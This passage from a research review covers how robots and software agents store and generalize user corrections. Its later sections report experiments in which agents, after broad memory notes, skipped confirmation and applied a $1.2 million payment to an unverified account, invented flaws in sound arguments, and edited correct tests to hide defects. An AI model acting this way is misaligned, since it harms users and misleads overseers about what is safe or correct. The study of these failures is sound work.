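| **Broken shelf, the next day** | 0.90 | 50 | 1 | 0.02 | Keep | 0.10 |
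| **Wet floor, ten minutes later** | 0.95 | 20 | 1 | 0.05 | Keep | 0.05 |
| **Wet floor, the next day** | 0.02 | 20 | 1 | 0.05 | Forget | 0.40 |
| **Another resident, whose wishes are unknown** | 0.50 | 1 | 3 | 0.75 | Forget | 0.50 |
| **A preference from a year ago** | 0.60 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | Keep | 0.40 |

The correction about the guest's elbow should outlast the task, because the guest will probably still be leaning on the table if the robot brings a second cup a minute later. It should expire by morning. The correction about the broken shelf has no predictable end date. The robot should keep plates off the shelf until someone repairs it, which could be tomorrow or next year.

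If the other resident wants the opposite, no single value of p works for both, because a shared rule would always be wrong for one of them, however sure the robot is of what each wants. A person may also mean a correction to last and later change their mind. In that case, the robot should stop using the correction, even though it was right to store it.

### Between forgetting and keeping

The simplest design resets the weights after each task. This limits a mistake to one trip, but the person has to correct the robot again the next day to protect the laptop.

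A robot can instead let a correction fade. If p halves every T hours, then after t hours

p(t) = p₀ · 2^(−t/T)

For the wet floor, with p₀ = 0.95 and T = 0.5, p falls below the threshold of 0.05 after just over two hours. But no single half-life suits every correction. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026), which concerns software rather than robots, separates lasting interests, such as a hobby, from those tied to a trip or purchase, which may expire afterwards. With the Kalman filter described earlier, the robot can instead keep its estimate but become less sure of it over time.

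A fixed time limit is also a poor way to decide when a correction about a broken shelf should end. A rule tied to a condition, such as "keep plates off this shelf while it is broken", ends at the right time if the robot can check the condition. The system in *Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback* (2024) uses a vision-language model to combine people's remarks with camera images and continuously update what the robot must avoid, such as a coffee spill.

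The robot must also remember the condition. *How Should a Home Robot Update Its Memories When Human Routines Change?* (Wang and Srivastava, 2026) tested this with the locations of household objects, not with corrections. In three simulated households, a resident fell ill for ten days, recovered, and fell ill again eight days later. During the illness, some objects moved to other rooms, such as a glass that moved to the bedside. Nobody told the robot about the illness.

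On the first day of the first illness, a robot that kept its raw sightings became 47 percentage points less likely to look in the right room first. When the illness returned, the drop was only 25 points. For a robot that kept only written notes, the drops were 51 and 48 points. These estimates are imprecise because they come from only three households, but a larger run with ten households suggests why the notes helped so little the second time. None of the 426 notes that placed an object in its sick-day room mentioned that anyone was sick. When the researchers told one system the cause, a later update removed that information in seven of eight runs.

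A correction could lose its reason in the same way, leaving "keep plates off the shelf" without "because it is broken". Keeping the original remark and the circumstances alongside the summary would help. Storage is unlikely to be an obstacle, since the raw sightings in this study took up less than 75 kilobytes a day.

A separate profile for each person would let a robot follow opposite preferences for two residents. Wang and colleagues tested this with CarryOn, which packed items for two users with different habits. The planner chose correctly in all 16 subtasks when it had one user's profile, in 16 of 18 when it had both, and in 16 of 20 without any personal habits to use. CarryOn gives the planner every user's profile and instructs it to apply only the profile of the person asking, so the separation depends on the model following that instruction.

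The robot also has to know who made a correction. CarryOn's planner treats the last person who identified themselves as the current user, so it could put a newcomer's remark in the wrong profile. Even accurate profiles don't determine what the robot should do when both residents are at the table and want different things.

A robot would avoid much of the guesswork by asking the person to confirm a correction before storing it. Unlike in the earlier case, where the robot asked because it couldn't explain the correction at all, here it understands the correction but doesn't know how long it should last. *EgoAsk* (Hu, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) studied the burden of such interruptions with 18 people who tidied objects in a simulated home. The participants taught a robot about their belongings in three ways: on their own initiative, by answering questions during the task, and by answering questions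 afterwards.

Eleven participants ranked being asked during the task first among the three methods, although some said the questions interrupted them. They reported less need to reconstruct the context than when they answered afterwards. Overall workload did not differ significantly between the methods. The questions were about things like who owned a cup, so the results are only a rough guide to how burdensome a question about a push would be. But asking right after a push probably has the same advantage, because the guest's elbow is still on the table then.

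A correction is safer to keep if it is easy to undo. If being able to undo it reduces the harm of a mistaken rule from 9 to 1, the threshold for keeping it falls from 0.9 to 0.5. The system in *A Glimpse into Long-term Physical Coexistence with Intelligent Robots* (2026) stores lasting preferences in text files that people can read and edit, separately from dated notes about daily events. A robot with numerical weights could log how much each push changed them and subtract any change the person rejects. This would not fully undo the mistake's effects, since later pushes might have been different without it. A policy retrained on many corrections at once is harder to repair, because the network doesn't store each lesson in a separate part.

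### One correction in a rearranged box

In *Pack It My Way*, Kotapati, Gao and Lin (2026) tested whether a single correction carries over to a new scene. Twelve people from a local university watched a seven-joint arm place an object in a container that already held two others. After they corrected the placement, the researchers rearranged the other two objects and had the robot pack again without help.

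Each participant did three tasks. In Protection, the robot had to use a soft object to protect a fragile one from a heavy one. In Compactness, participants specified how tightly to pack the objects. In Grouping, the robot had to place an object near another of the same category. Participants made each correction twice, once through a remote expert who steered the arm and once through a voice agent that converted set phrases into positions.

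The robot stored the correction as a relation, such as a distance and direction from another object, so it could calculate a new position when that object moved. The table compares packing quality for the corrected placement and the placement in the rearranged box.

| | Correction through the expert | Correction through the voice agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Protection** | No significant change | No significant change |
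| **Compactness** | Better | Better |
| **Grouping** | No significant change | Worse |

Compactness improved because the same relation produced a tighter arrangement with the objects in their new positions. The robot learned nothing further between the two placements, since nobody corrected it. Tighter packing also scored higher even though participants could ask for loose packing, so the Compactness score did not directly measure whether the robot followed their wishes.

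The decline in Grouping shows how a relation can lose the reason for a correction. The score was

1 − (distance to the related object) / (sum of the distances to both objects)

Suppose the robot stores "group it with Object 2" as "8 cm to the right of Object 2", and the unrelated object is 20 cm to the left of Object 2. The packed object is then 8 cm from Object 2, the related object, and 28 cm from the unrelated one, for a score of 0.78. If someone moves the unrelated object to 16 cm to the right of Object 2, the same rule puts the packed object halfway between Object 2 and the unrelated object, and the score falls to 0.5. The robot still follows its stored rule but no longer groups the objects. Kotapati and colleagues recommend storing the category relationship itself, confirming the robot's interpretation before it moves, and letting people revise it.

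The study had only 12 participants, too few to rule out a moderate decline in the other tasks. It also did not compare the robot that stored the relation with one that discarded the correction or one that reused the same spot in the rearranged box, so its results don't show how much storing the relation helped. Each session lasted about 90 minutes, so the study tested transfer to a new scene but not to a later day.

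### When people change their minds

CarryOn's test of revised preferences comes closer to everyday use. The system is meant to save lasting preferences but not temporary requests. In one example, Bob says he takes his charger everywhere and has to leave by five that day, and the system saves only the charger habit.

Wang and colleagues had a real robot make sandwiches from toast, lettuce and ham. The planner chose all 24 subtasks correctly when the request described the sandwich. It again chose all 24 correctly when the user had stated a preference in an earlier conversation and, after a restart, asked only for a sandwich. After the user revised the preference in another conversation, the planner followed the revision in 20 of 24 subtasks.

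The researchers don't explain the four failures. In their example, a vegetarian starts eating ham, so following the old preference would only leave out the ham. If someone who ate ham became a vegetarian, the same mistake would put ham in their sandwich.

The test was also small. Each sandwich in the example takes three or four subtasks, so 24 subtasks would make only six to eight sandwiches. Wang and colleagues report no outside participants, and they compared CarryOn with a request that spelled out the preference, not with another kind of memory. Because the revision was part of the conversation, the results show that CarryOn can usually update a preference when a user states a new one, but not how often it mistakes a temporary wish for a lasting one.

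People often don't say when they change their minds, so the robot finds out only when it does something wrong. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 40 simulated users and simulated household tasks. In the paper's example, an agent learns that Kate likes Coke and stores the exception that she wants tea when she is sleepy. Later, her preference changes to coffee. The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent completed correctly in tests before and after the users' preferences changed. The agents had a chance to learn before each test.

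| | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| **No memory** | 32.3 | 44.8 |
| **Asks before acting** | 54.1 | 35.7 |
| **Learns from corrections after acting** | 67.9 | 68.3 |
| **Does both** | 70.5 | 68.8 |

After the preferences changed, the agent that could ask only before acting did worse than the one with no memory. Its stored notes had made it confident, so it rarely asked and kept using outdated preferences. Asking can help a robot decide whether to store a correction, but the robot still needs a way to learn that the correction no longer applies. *Personalizing Embodied Multimodal Large Language Model Agents over Long-term User Interactions* (2026) includes a similar test of whether agents use the latest valid information instead of outdated associations.

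Liang and colleagues also prove that if an agent learns from its first mistake after each change, its expected number of mistakes stays proportional to the number of changes, as long as it faces no other ambiguity. If the agent is not corrected after it acts, mistakes can keep accumulating for as long as it is in use. The proof assumes that one correction reveals the right action. A push often reveals much less, so a robot arm might need several pushes to replace an old preference.

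### Whether people meant their corrections to last

All of these designs depend on p, but researchers have little data for estimating it. A short search of papers from 2024 onwards found no study that asked people who had just corrected a robot whether they meant the correction to last.

Researchers could have asked participants in existing experiments how long they wanted their corrections to last. Asking about even a sample of the 3,585 corrections in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* would have provided a first estimate. In the user study for *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior*, people gave a series of five corrections, and the robot carried what it learned from each one into the next stage. But the researchers had chosen the preference for the participants, so the study couldn't show how long people would want their own corrections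 to last.

The closest evidence comes from a study of the Nest, a thermostat that learned a heating and cooling schedule from its users' adjustments. Yang and Newman (2013), in *Learning from a Learning Thermostat*, interviewed 23 people in 19 households. One man turned the temperature down for his pregnant daughter during her visit, and the thermostat learned to do so every day. Another set the schedule by hand because he didn't want the thermostat to learn from his family. A third deleted the temporary changes it had stored. It then stopped learning from him, and he didn't know why.

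Nine participants, many of whom kept regular schedules or steady temperatures, said the thermostat remembered their settings well enough. The interviews show that people make both lasting and temporary adjustments, but not how often they make each kind. Most of the participants were also men with technical skills and a strong interest in new devices.

Yang and Newman proposed "exception flagging", in which a device learns from adjustments by default but lets people mark the ones it should ignore. They doubted that people would always know at the time which adjustments were exceptions. A host who pushes a robot arm away from a guest's elbow probably knows that the correction is an exception, but someone who turns down the heating for a visiting daughter may not know how long she will stay, and so whether to flag the change.

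## Software agents that turn corrections into standing rules

Researchers know little about how long people want robots to remember corrections, but software agents show what can happen when a system stores them. A software agent uses a language model to carry out tasks with tools, for example by editing files or running commands. People correct these agents in writing every day, and many of the agents save notes about the corrections for later sessions. According to Anthropic's documentation, its coding agent, Claude Code, writes its own notes "based on your corrections and preferences" and reads them at the start of every conversation.

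Because the notes are text, researchers can compare them with what the user said. They can also give an agent the same new task many times, with and without a note. This lets them count cases of under-generalization and over-generalization.

The comparison with robots is weak in some respects. The hardest step for a robot arm is inferring the complaint from a force, and an agent that reads "clean up your debug files" doesn't have to do this. A weight in a robot's objective also affects every plan the robot makes, while a language model rereads its stored notes each time and may ignore them or apply them too broadly. The findings therefore apply best to robots that store spoken corrections as text, and least to arms that adjust weights after a push. Most of the experiments on agents also use scripted or simulated users.

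### Remembering a correction without following it

Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *TellOnce*, began with about two months of one person's work with coding agents. In 32 long transcripts, they found 142 cases where an agent had done something that the user's corrections ruled out. They turned 19 of these cases into new tasks, with 29 checks of whether the agent did what the user had wanted. The task descriptions did not mention the user's preferences. For example, the user once complained, "You left debug files again. Clean them before stopping." The new task tested whether an agent would remove its debug files without a reminder.

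The researchers tested six models and gave each one the user's earlier corrections in several forms. The table shows the average percentage of checks that the agents passed.

| What the agent had | Checks passed |
|---|---|
| **Only the task** | 31.6% |
| **Up to five related notes, retrieved by Mem0, a standard memory system** | 42.5% |
| **The written rules relevant to the task** | 54.0% |
| **All 29 written rules** | 55.0% |
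| **The relevant rules, with their scope and a way to check the result** | 70.1% |

Even agents that were shown every rule failed 45 percent of the checks, so finding the right rule was only part of the problem. Some acknowledged the correction or repeated it in their plans but didn't carry it out. Others treated it as less important than finishing the task. A robot arm that plans with learned weights is less prone to this mistake because its planner has to use them to find the best path.

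The percentages describe one user's preferences, so they can't be generalized to all users. The best-performing condition combined two changes, a stated scope and a check, so the test can't separate their effects. The checking criteria may also have shown the agents roughly what the graders would look for.

A larger test used three simulated users, who corrected the agents during a first set of tasks. The researchers then froze each agent's memory and gave it new tasks without further corrections. On one set of office-style tasks, a GPT-5.6 model without memory violated at least one preference in 99.8 percent of rounds. The rate was 73.6 percent with the best competing memory system and 34.7 percent with TellOnce. On travel-planning tasks, the corresponding rates were 56.5, 36.5 and 13.6 percent. The agents completed about as many tasks correctly as before.

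Checking helped much more on the office-style tasks than on the travel tasks. Without checking, an agent given the relevant rules as text violated preferences in 49.8 percent of rounds on the office-style tasks and 14.3 percent on the travel tasks. The violation rate counts only failures to follow a preference that applied, so it gives little information about rules the agent followed where they didn't apply.

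### How TellOnce decides what to keep

TellOnce first checks each message on its own for a possible lesson, and leans towards finding one in unclear cases. If it finds one, a language model reads the recent conversation to identify what the user rejected and what they still accept, and supports its interpretation with exact quotations. TellOnce then compares the lesson with the existing rules and adds, revises or replaces a rule. If the requested behavior or its scope is still unclear, it doesn't create a lasting rule.

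The user's wording largely determines whether a correction becomes a standing rule. "For this refactor only, add no dependencies" is temporary, while "in this project, do not add new dependencies" becomes a rule for that project. If a user who normally wants short answers says "be detailed this time", the agent gives a long answer and TellOnce leaves the stored preference unchanged, whereas "from now on, be more detailed" changes the preference.

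Zhou and colleagues tested this step separately on 192 instructions. TellOnce rejected all 48 that applied only to the current task and kept 113 of the 120 that were meant to last. It held back all 24 that described a lasting behavior without making clear when it should apply. With a different language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, it held back only 18 of those 24.

These results are good, but the researchers worded each instruction so that it had a correct classification, and a remark such as "not like that" may not have one. TellOnce also forgot seven lasting instructions but kept no temporary ones. By the threshold for keeping a correction, this caution suits preferences that are easy to repeat but would be much less suitable for a nut allergy.

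As an agent stores more rules, it becomes more likely to miss relevant ones and to select irrelevant ones. When the number of stored rules rose from 47 to 497, the share of relevant rules that TellOnce selected for a task fell from 93.3 to 80.0 percent, and the share of its selections that were relevant fell from 84.8 to 70.2 percent. This test used only 16 tasks, but someone who corrects an agent several times a day could accumulate hundreds of rules within a year.

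### When permission for a chore covers a payment

Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Trap*, studied the opposite error. They define a memory trap as a case in which an agent overgeneralizes from a harmless interaction and then behaves unsafely or unreliably on a later task. This can happen in two ways:

- **While writing:** the agent saves a note that is broader than what the user said.
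- **While acting:** the agent applies a memory more broadly than the memory itself warrants, even if the record is accurate.

Suppose a user tells an agent to delete a scratch file without asking first, and the agent saves a note about this for later tasks. An accurate note would limit the permission to deleting scratch files, while a shortened one might be just "act without asking". If one in ten later tasks is deleting a scratch file, an agent that follows the shortened note literally will also act without asking on the other nine. An agent with the accurate note would make this mistake only if it applied the permission more broadly than the note allows.

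To test this, the researchers had agents do 20 small coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. When the agent asked for confirmation, a scripted user objected with a phrase like "you don't need to keep asking me". The agent finished the chore and wrote a note. In a new session, it received the note and one of 300 simulated high-stakes tasks. In 200 of these, the files contained a reason to ask the user before going ahead. In the other 100, no user was available, but an optional check would have revealed the problem. The researchers instructed the agent in the new session to be careful with risky or irreversible actions and to check with the user when warranted.

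Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 acted unsafely less than 1 percent of the time without a note. With one, the rate rose to 66 to 81 percent for Sonnet 4.6 and 35 to 58 percent for Opus 4.7, depending on the type of task. In one example, a user asked Sonnet 4.6 to apply settings that would have sent a $1.2 million payment run to an unverified account. It flagged the account in all ten runs without a note, but applied the settings in all ten runs with a note from a deletion chore.

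The notes were usually much broader than the instructions behind them. A language model rated both on a five-level scale, from permission for a single action on one occasion to general permission for irreversible actions that affect other people. It rated 93.0 percent of 599 notes as broader than the instruction, by an average of about two levels. One note began, "Does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions".

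Some of the scope ratings may be open to the objection that "you don't need to keep asking me" sounds like a standing preference, so the agents only did as they were told. But this doesn't explain the unsafe actions. Someone tired of questions about scratch files hasn't agreed to send money to an unverified account. The agents also skipped checks they could have run without bothering anyone, though no user had told them to skip these.

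Liang and colleagues designed every high-stakes task to fall outside the scope of the permission. Their results therefore show how agents behave when a note doesn't cover the task, but not how often this happens in ordinary use. They also automatically gave the agent one short memory, whereas a working agent may have to choose from hundreds.

Agents can also apply memories about people where they don't fit. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* describes a benchmark of 105 scenarios in which stored traits such as impatience or cost-consciousness were irrelevant but still affected how seven leading models used their tools. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) gives an example in which an agent recommended that a whole group make decisions the way one user did.

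### Notes, transcripts and exceptions

Liang and colleagues also gave agents the raw transcript of the chore instead of a note, to separate the two kinds of overgeneralization. A transcript is an accurate record, so any unsafe behavior it causes must come from how the agent applies it. The table shows the percentage of runs with unsafe actions on the 200 tasks where the agent should have asked the user, averaged over everyday and coding tasks.

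| Model | No memory | Transcript | Note |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6** | 0.5 | 33.4 | 80.1 |
| **Claude Opus 4.7** | 0.5 | 17.0 | 53.5 |
| **Claude Sonnet 5** | 8.2 | 11.4 | 38.7 |
| **Claude Opus 4.8** | 1.3 | 15.7 | 15.7 |
| **Claude Fable 5** | 0.8 | 2.3 | 4.9 |

For most of these models, notes did far more harm than transcripts. But the difference between the two columns doesn't measure how much of the harm came from overly broad wording. Notes rated in the lower part of the scale still led to unsafe actions 79.1 percent of the time, compared with 86.0 percent for the broadest. Even a fairly narrow short note may influence an agent more strongly than the same permission buried in a transcript.

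Transcripts were not always safer than notes. In 47 of the tasks, the agent had to apply a batch of supposedly reviewed decisions, one of which was wrong. Sonnet 4.6 acted unsafely about 83 percent of the time on these tasks, whether it had a note or a transcript. Liang and colleagues could not explain why batches had this effect.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 wrote narrower notes than the Claude models. Only 15 percent of its notes about permission stated a standing rule, compared with 69 to 94 percent for the Claude models. Its notes still made it act unsafely more often on every type of task.

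Permission notes barely affected Fable 5, the strongest Claude model in the study, but other corrections changed its behavior a great deal. In another experiment, users described a setback, such as a failed exam, and complained that earlier feedback had reassured them instead of catching their errors. The agents saved notes about this and later reviewed 40 sound arguments. Without notes, no model claimed to find flaws in more than 4 percent of them. With notes, Fable 5 did so in 53.9 percent and Sonnet 5 in 64.5 percent. The users had asked for stricter feedback, but not for the agents to invent mistakes.

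The gap between notes and transcripts was largest in an experiment on software tests, although there the agents learned from a procedure that had worked, not from a user's correction. The agents repaired ten outdated tests for programs that were correct. One typical note was "solution.py is frozen; when a test disagrees, update the test." They then faced a correct test and a program with a broken safeguard, such as a faulty permission check. Sonnet 5 changed the correct test to hide the defect in 82.3 percent of runs with its notes, 0.8 percent with transcripts and 3.2 percent with no memory. Its notes recorded the repair but not why it had been right, and the same could happen with the rule about the broken shelf.

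### Training a model on where feedback stops

Researchers had described this problem in language models before agents commonly kept notes. *RLVF* (Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2024) called it the overgeneralization of verbal feedback. One of its examples is "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss," which may also lead a model to stop using emojis in messages to friends.

Their method turns one sentence of feedback into training data. Suppose a user wants answers to specific Python coding questions to contain only code. GPT-4 writes requests to which the feedback applies, such as "Write a basic Queue class in Python." It also writes requests that look related but fall outside the feedback's scope, such as "Is Python or Julia more popular for NLP?" A third group of requests, unrelated to the feedback, comes from an existing dataset. One example is a question about the Haitian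 revolution.

The model answers all of these requests as it normally would. For the requests within scope, it also rewrites its answer to follow the feedback. Training then minimizes

total loss = L(in scope) + λ₁ · L(unrelated) + λ₂ · L(near misses)

The first term teaches the model to prefer its rewritten answers to its original ones. The other two, weighted by λ₁ and λ₂, teach it to keep giving its original answers everywhere else. The near misses teach the model the limits of a rule, as the closed-cup examples did for a robot learning a rule about open cups.

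Stephan and colleagues tested 100 pieces of feedback on a small language model. In the table, the first score measures how much better the model followed the feedback where it applied, with 1 as the maximum. The second measures how much its behavior changed where the feedback didn't apply, so 0 is best.

| Method | Improvement within scope | Change outside scope |
|---|---|---|
| **Feedback in the prompt** | 0.677 | 0.503 |
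| **Feedback in the prompt, with reasoning first about whether it applies** | 0.402 | 0.246 |
| **Training only on requests within scope** | 0.326 | 0.517 |
| **Training on all three groups** | 0.563 | 0.150 |

Compared with putting the feedback in the prompt, the full method reduced unwanted changes by 70 percent but lost 17 percent of the improvement within scope. Unwanted changes fell by roughly half when the model was asked to reason first about whether the feedback applied, but this lost much more of the improvement. Training without the near misses and unrelated requests did worse than the full method on both measures.

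The model in this study is far weaker than current ones, so the scores are weak evidence of how often today's agents would make these mistakes. Every piece of feedback was also meant to apply only in some contexts, and GPT-4 had to guess which ones. If it guessed wrong, the model would learn the wrong scope. That is a bigger risk with a remark like "you don't need to keep asking me", which doesn't specify a scope, than with one about emails to a boss.

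Newer work also stores feedback by training the model. *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026) describes agents that turn feedback about a mistake into a small update to the model's weights, retry the task with that update, and keep it for later. The agents got better at new tasks without losing existing abilities. But an agent could keep its abilities and still apply a lesson where it doesn't belong, so a test of scope would also need tasks that closely resemble the original but don't call for the lesson.

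### Limiting what a stored correction can do

One remedy is to classify corrections before storing them. *MindMemOS* (2026), from Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab, describes a memory system that reviews recent conversations for corrections and classifies them as temporary, situational or long-term. The system stores situational corrections with the conditions under which they apply, and long-term ones as general preferences or facts. It does not store temporary corrections as new memories, but it may use them to remove old notes that wrongly preserved a one-off request.

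The evidence for this part of the system is a single example. An agent predicting which invitation a tired user would accept first chose a board-game afternoon with friends. After the system processed feedback about her preferences, the agent correctly chose coffee with one person. The researchers acknowledge that one case doesn't show a general improvement. TellOnce's test on 192 instructions is much better evidence that a system can distinguish temporary corrections from lasting ones, at least when the wording is clear.

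Another remedy is to store each rule with the conditions in which it applies. *Decision Context* (Vahdat and Vaezipoor, 2026) presents a system that turns each correction into a short command with a trigger. To choose the trigger, a language model looks for the point in the original task where knowing the rule would have prevented the mistake. In later tasks, the system gives the agent general formatting rules at the start and adds other rules when their triggers come up. If two users have given conflicting corrections, it gives priority to the rule from the user making the current request.

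The researchers tested this on 71 scenarios in which an agent received corrections while working on one company and then worked on another. The agent followed the corrections 95 percent of the time with the system, 55 percent when it retrieved passages from old conversations, and 10 percent with no memory. On the eight scenarios that tested whether rules stayed within their scope, the scores were 96, 65 and 50 percent, in the same order. One of these eight tested whether the agent applied a correction where it didn't belong. The agent scored 100 percent with no memory, 40 percent with retrieved passages, zero with three more elaborate versions of the system, and 100 percent with the final version.

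Vahdat and Vaezipoor built both the system and the test, and each version added several changes at once, so it isn't clear how much the triggers contributed. They found that attaching a one-sentence reason to each rule didn't help and sometimes made compliance slightly worse, because the model occasionally used the reason to override the rule. But their test mostly rewarded following rules. An agent about to send $1.2 million to an unverified account should override a rule about not asking questions, and a reason stating that the rule came from a deleted scratch file might help it do so.

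Accurate conditions may not be enough, since agents in the memory-trap experiments overgeneralized even from full transcripts. Liang and colleagues suggest but did not test training models to write notes that record the task, the occasion and who gave permission, and to treat remembered preferences as evidence rather than instructions when the stakes are high.

A system can also give current instructions priority over stored rules. TellOnce instructs the agent to do this, which suits requests like "be detailed this time". But Zhou and colleagues didn't measure the effect separately, and the approach helps only if the current instructions address the point at issue. In the payment example, the user's request included "just push it through". The agent's general instructions told it to check risky actions with the user, but it still followed the note.

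If a bad note is already in memory, editing it seems to work better than telling the agent to disregard it. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) tested agents that had saved questionable claims from users, and found that editing the notes reduced later failures more than taking the claim back in conversation. With one agent framework, two rounds of editing lowered the failure rate from 35.3 to 29.9 percent, even though about three quarters of the saved claims remained in the notes. A strong instruction before the agent wrote anything lowered the rate to 29.3 percent.

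Liang and colleagues also propose that agents ask the user before relying on a remembered preference to take an irreversible action. They haven't tested this either, but developers could enforce it outside the model. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude treats its notes as context rather than enforced settings, and users who want to block an action regardless of what Claude decides should use a separate control called a hook. But a rule based only on irreversibility would bring back the original annoyance, because deleting a scratch file is irreversible too, so the agent would also have to judge how much is at stake.
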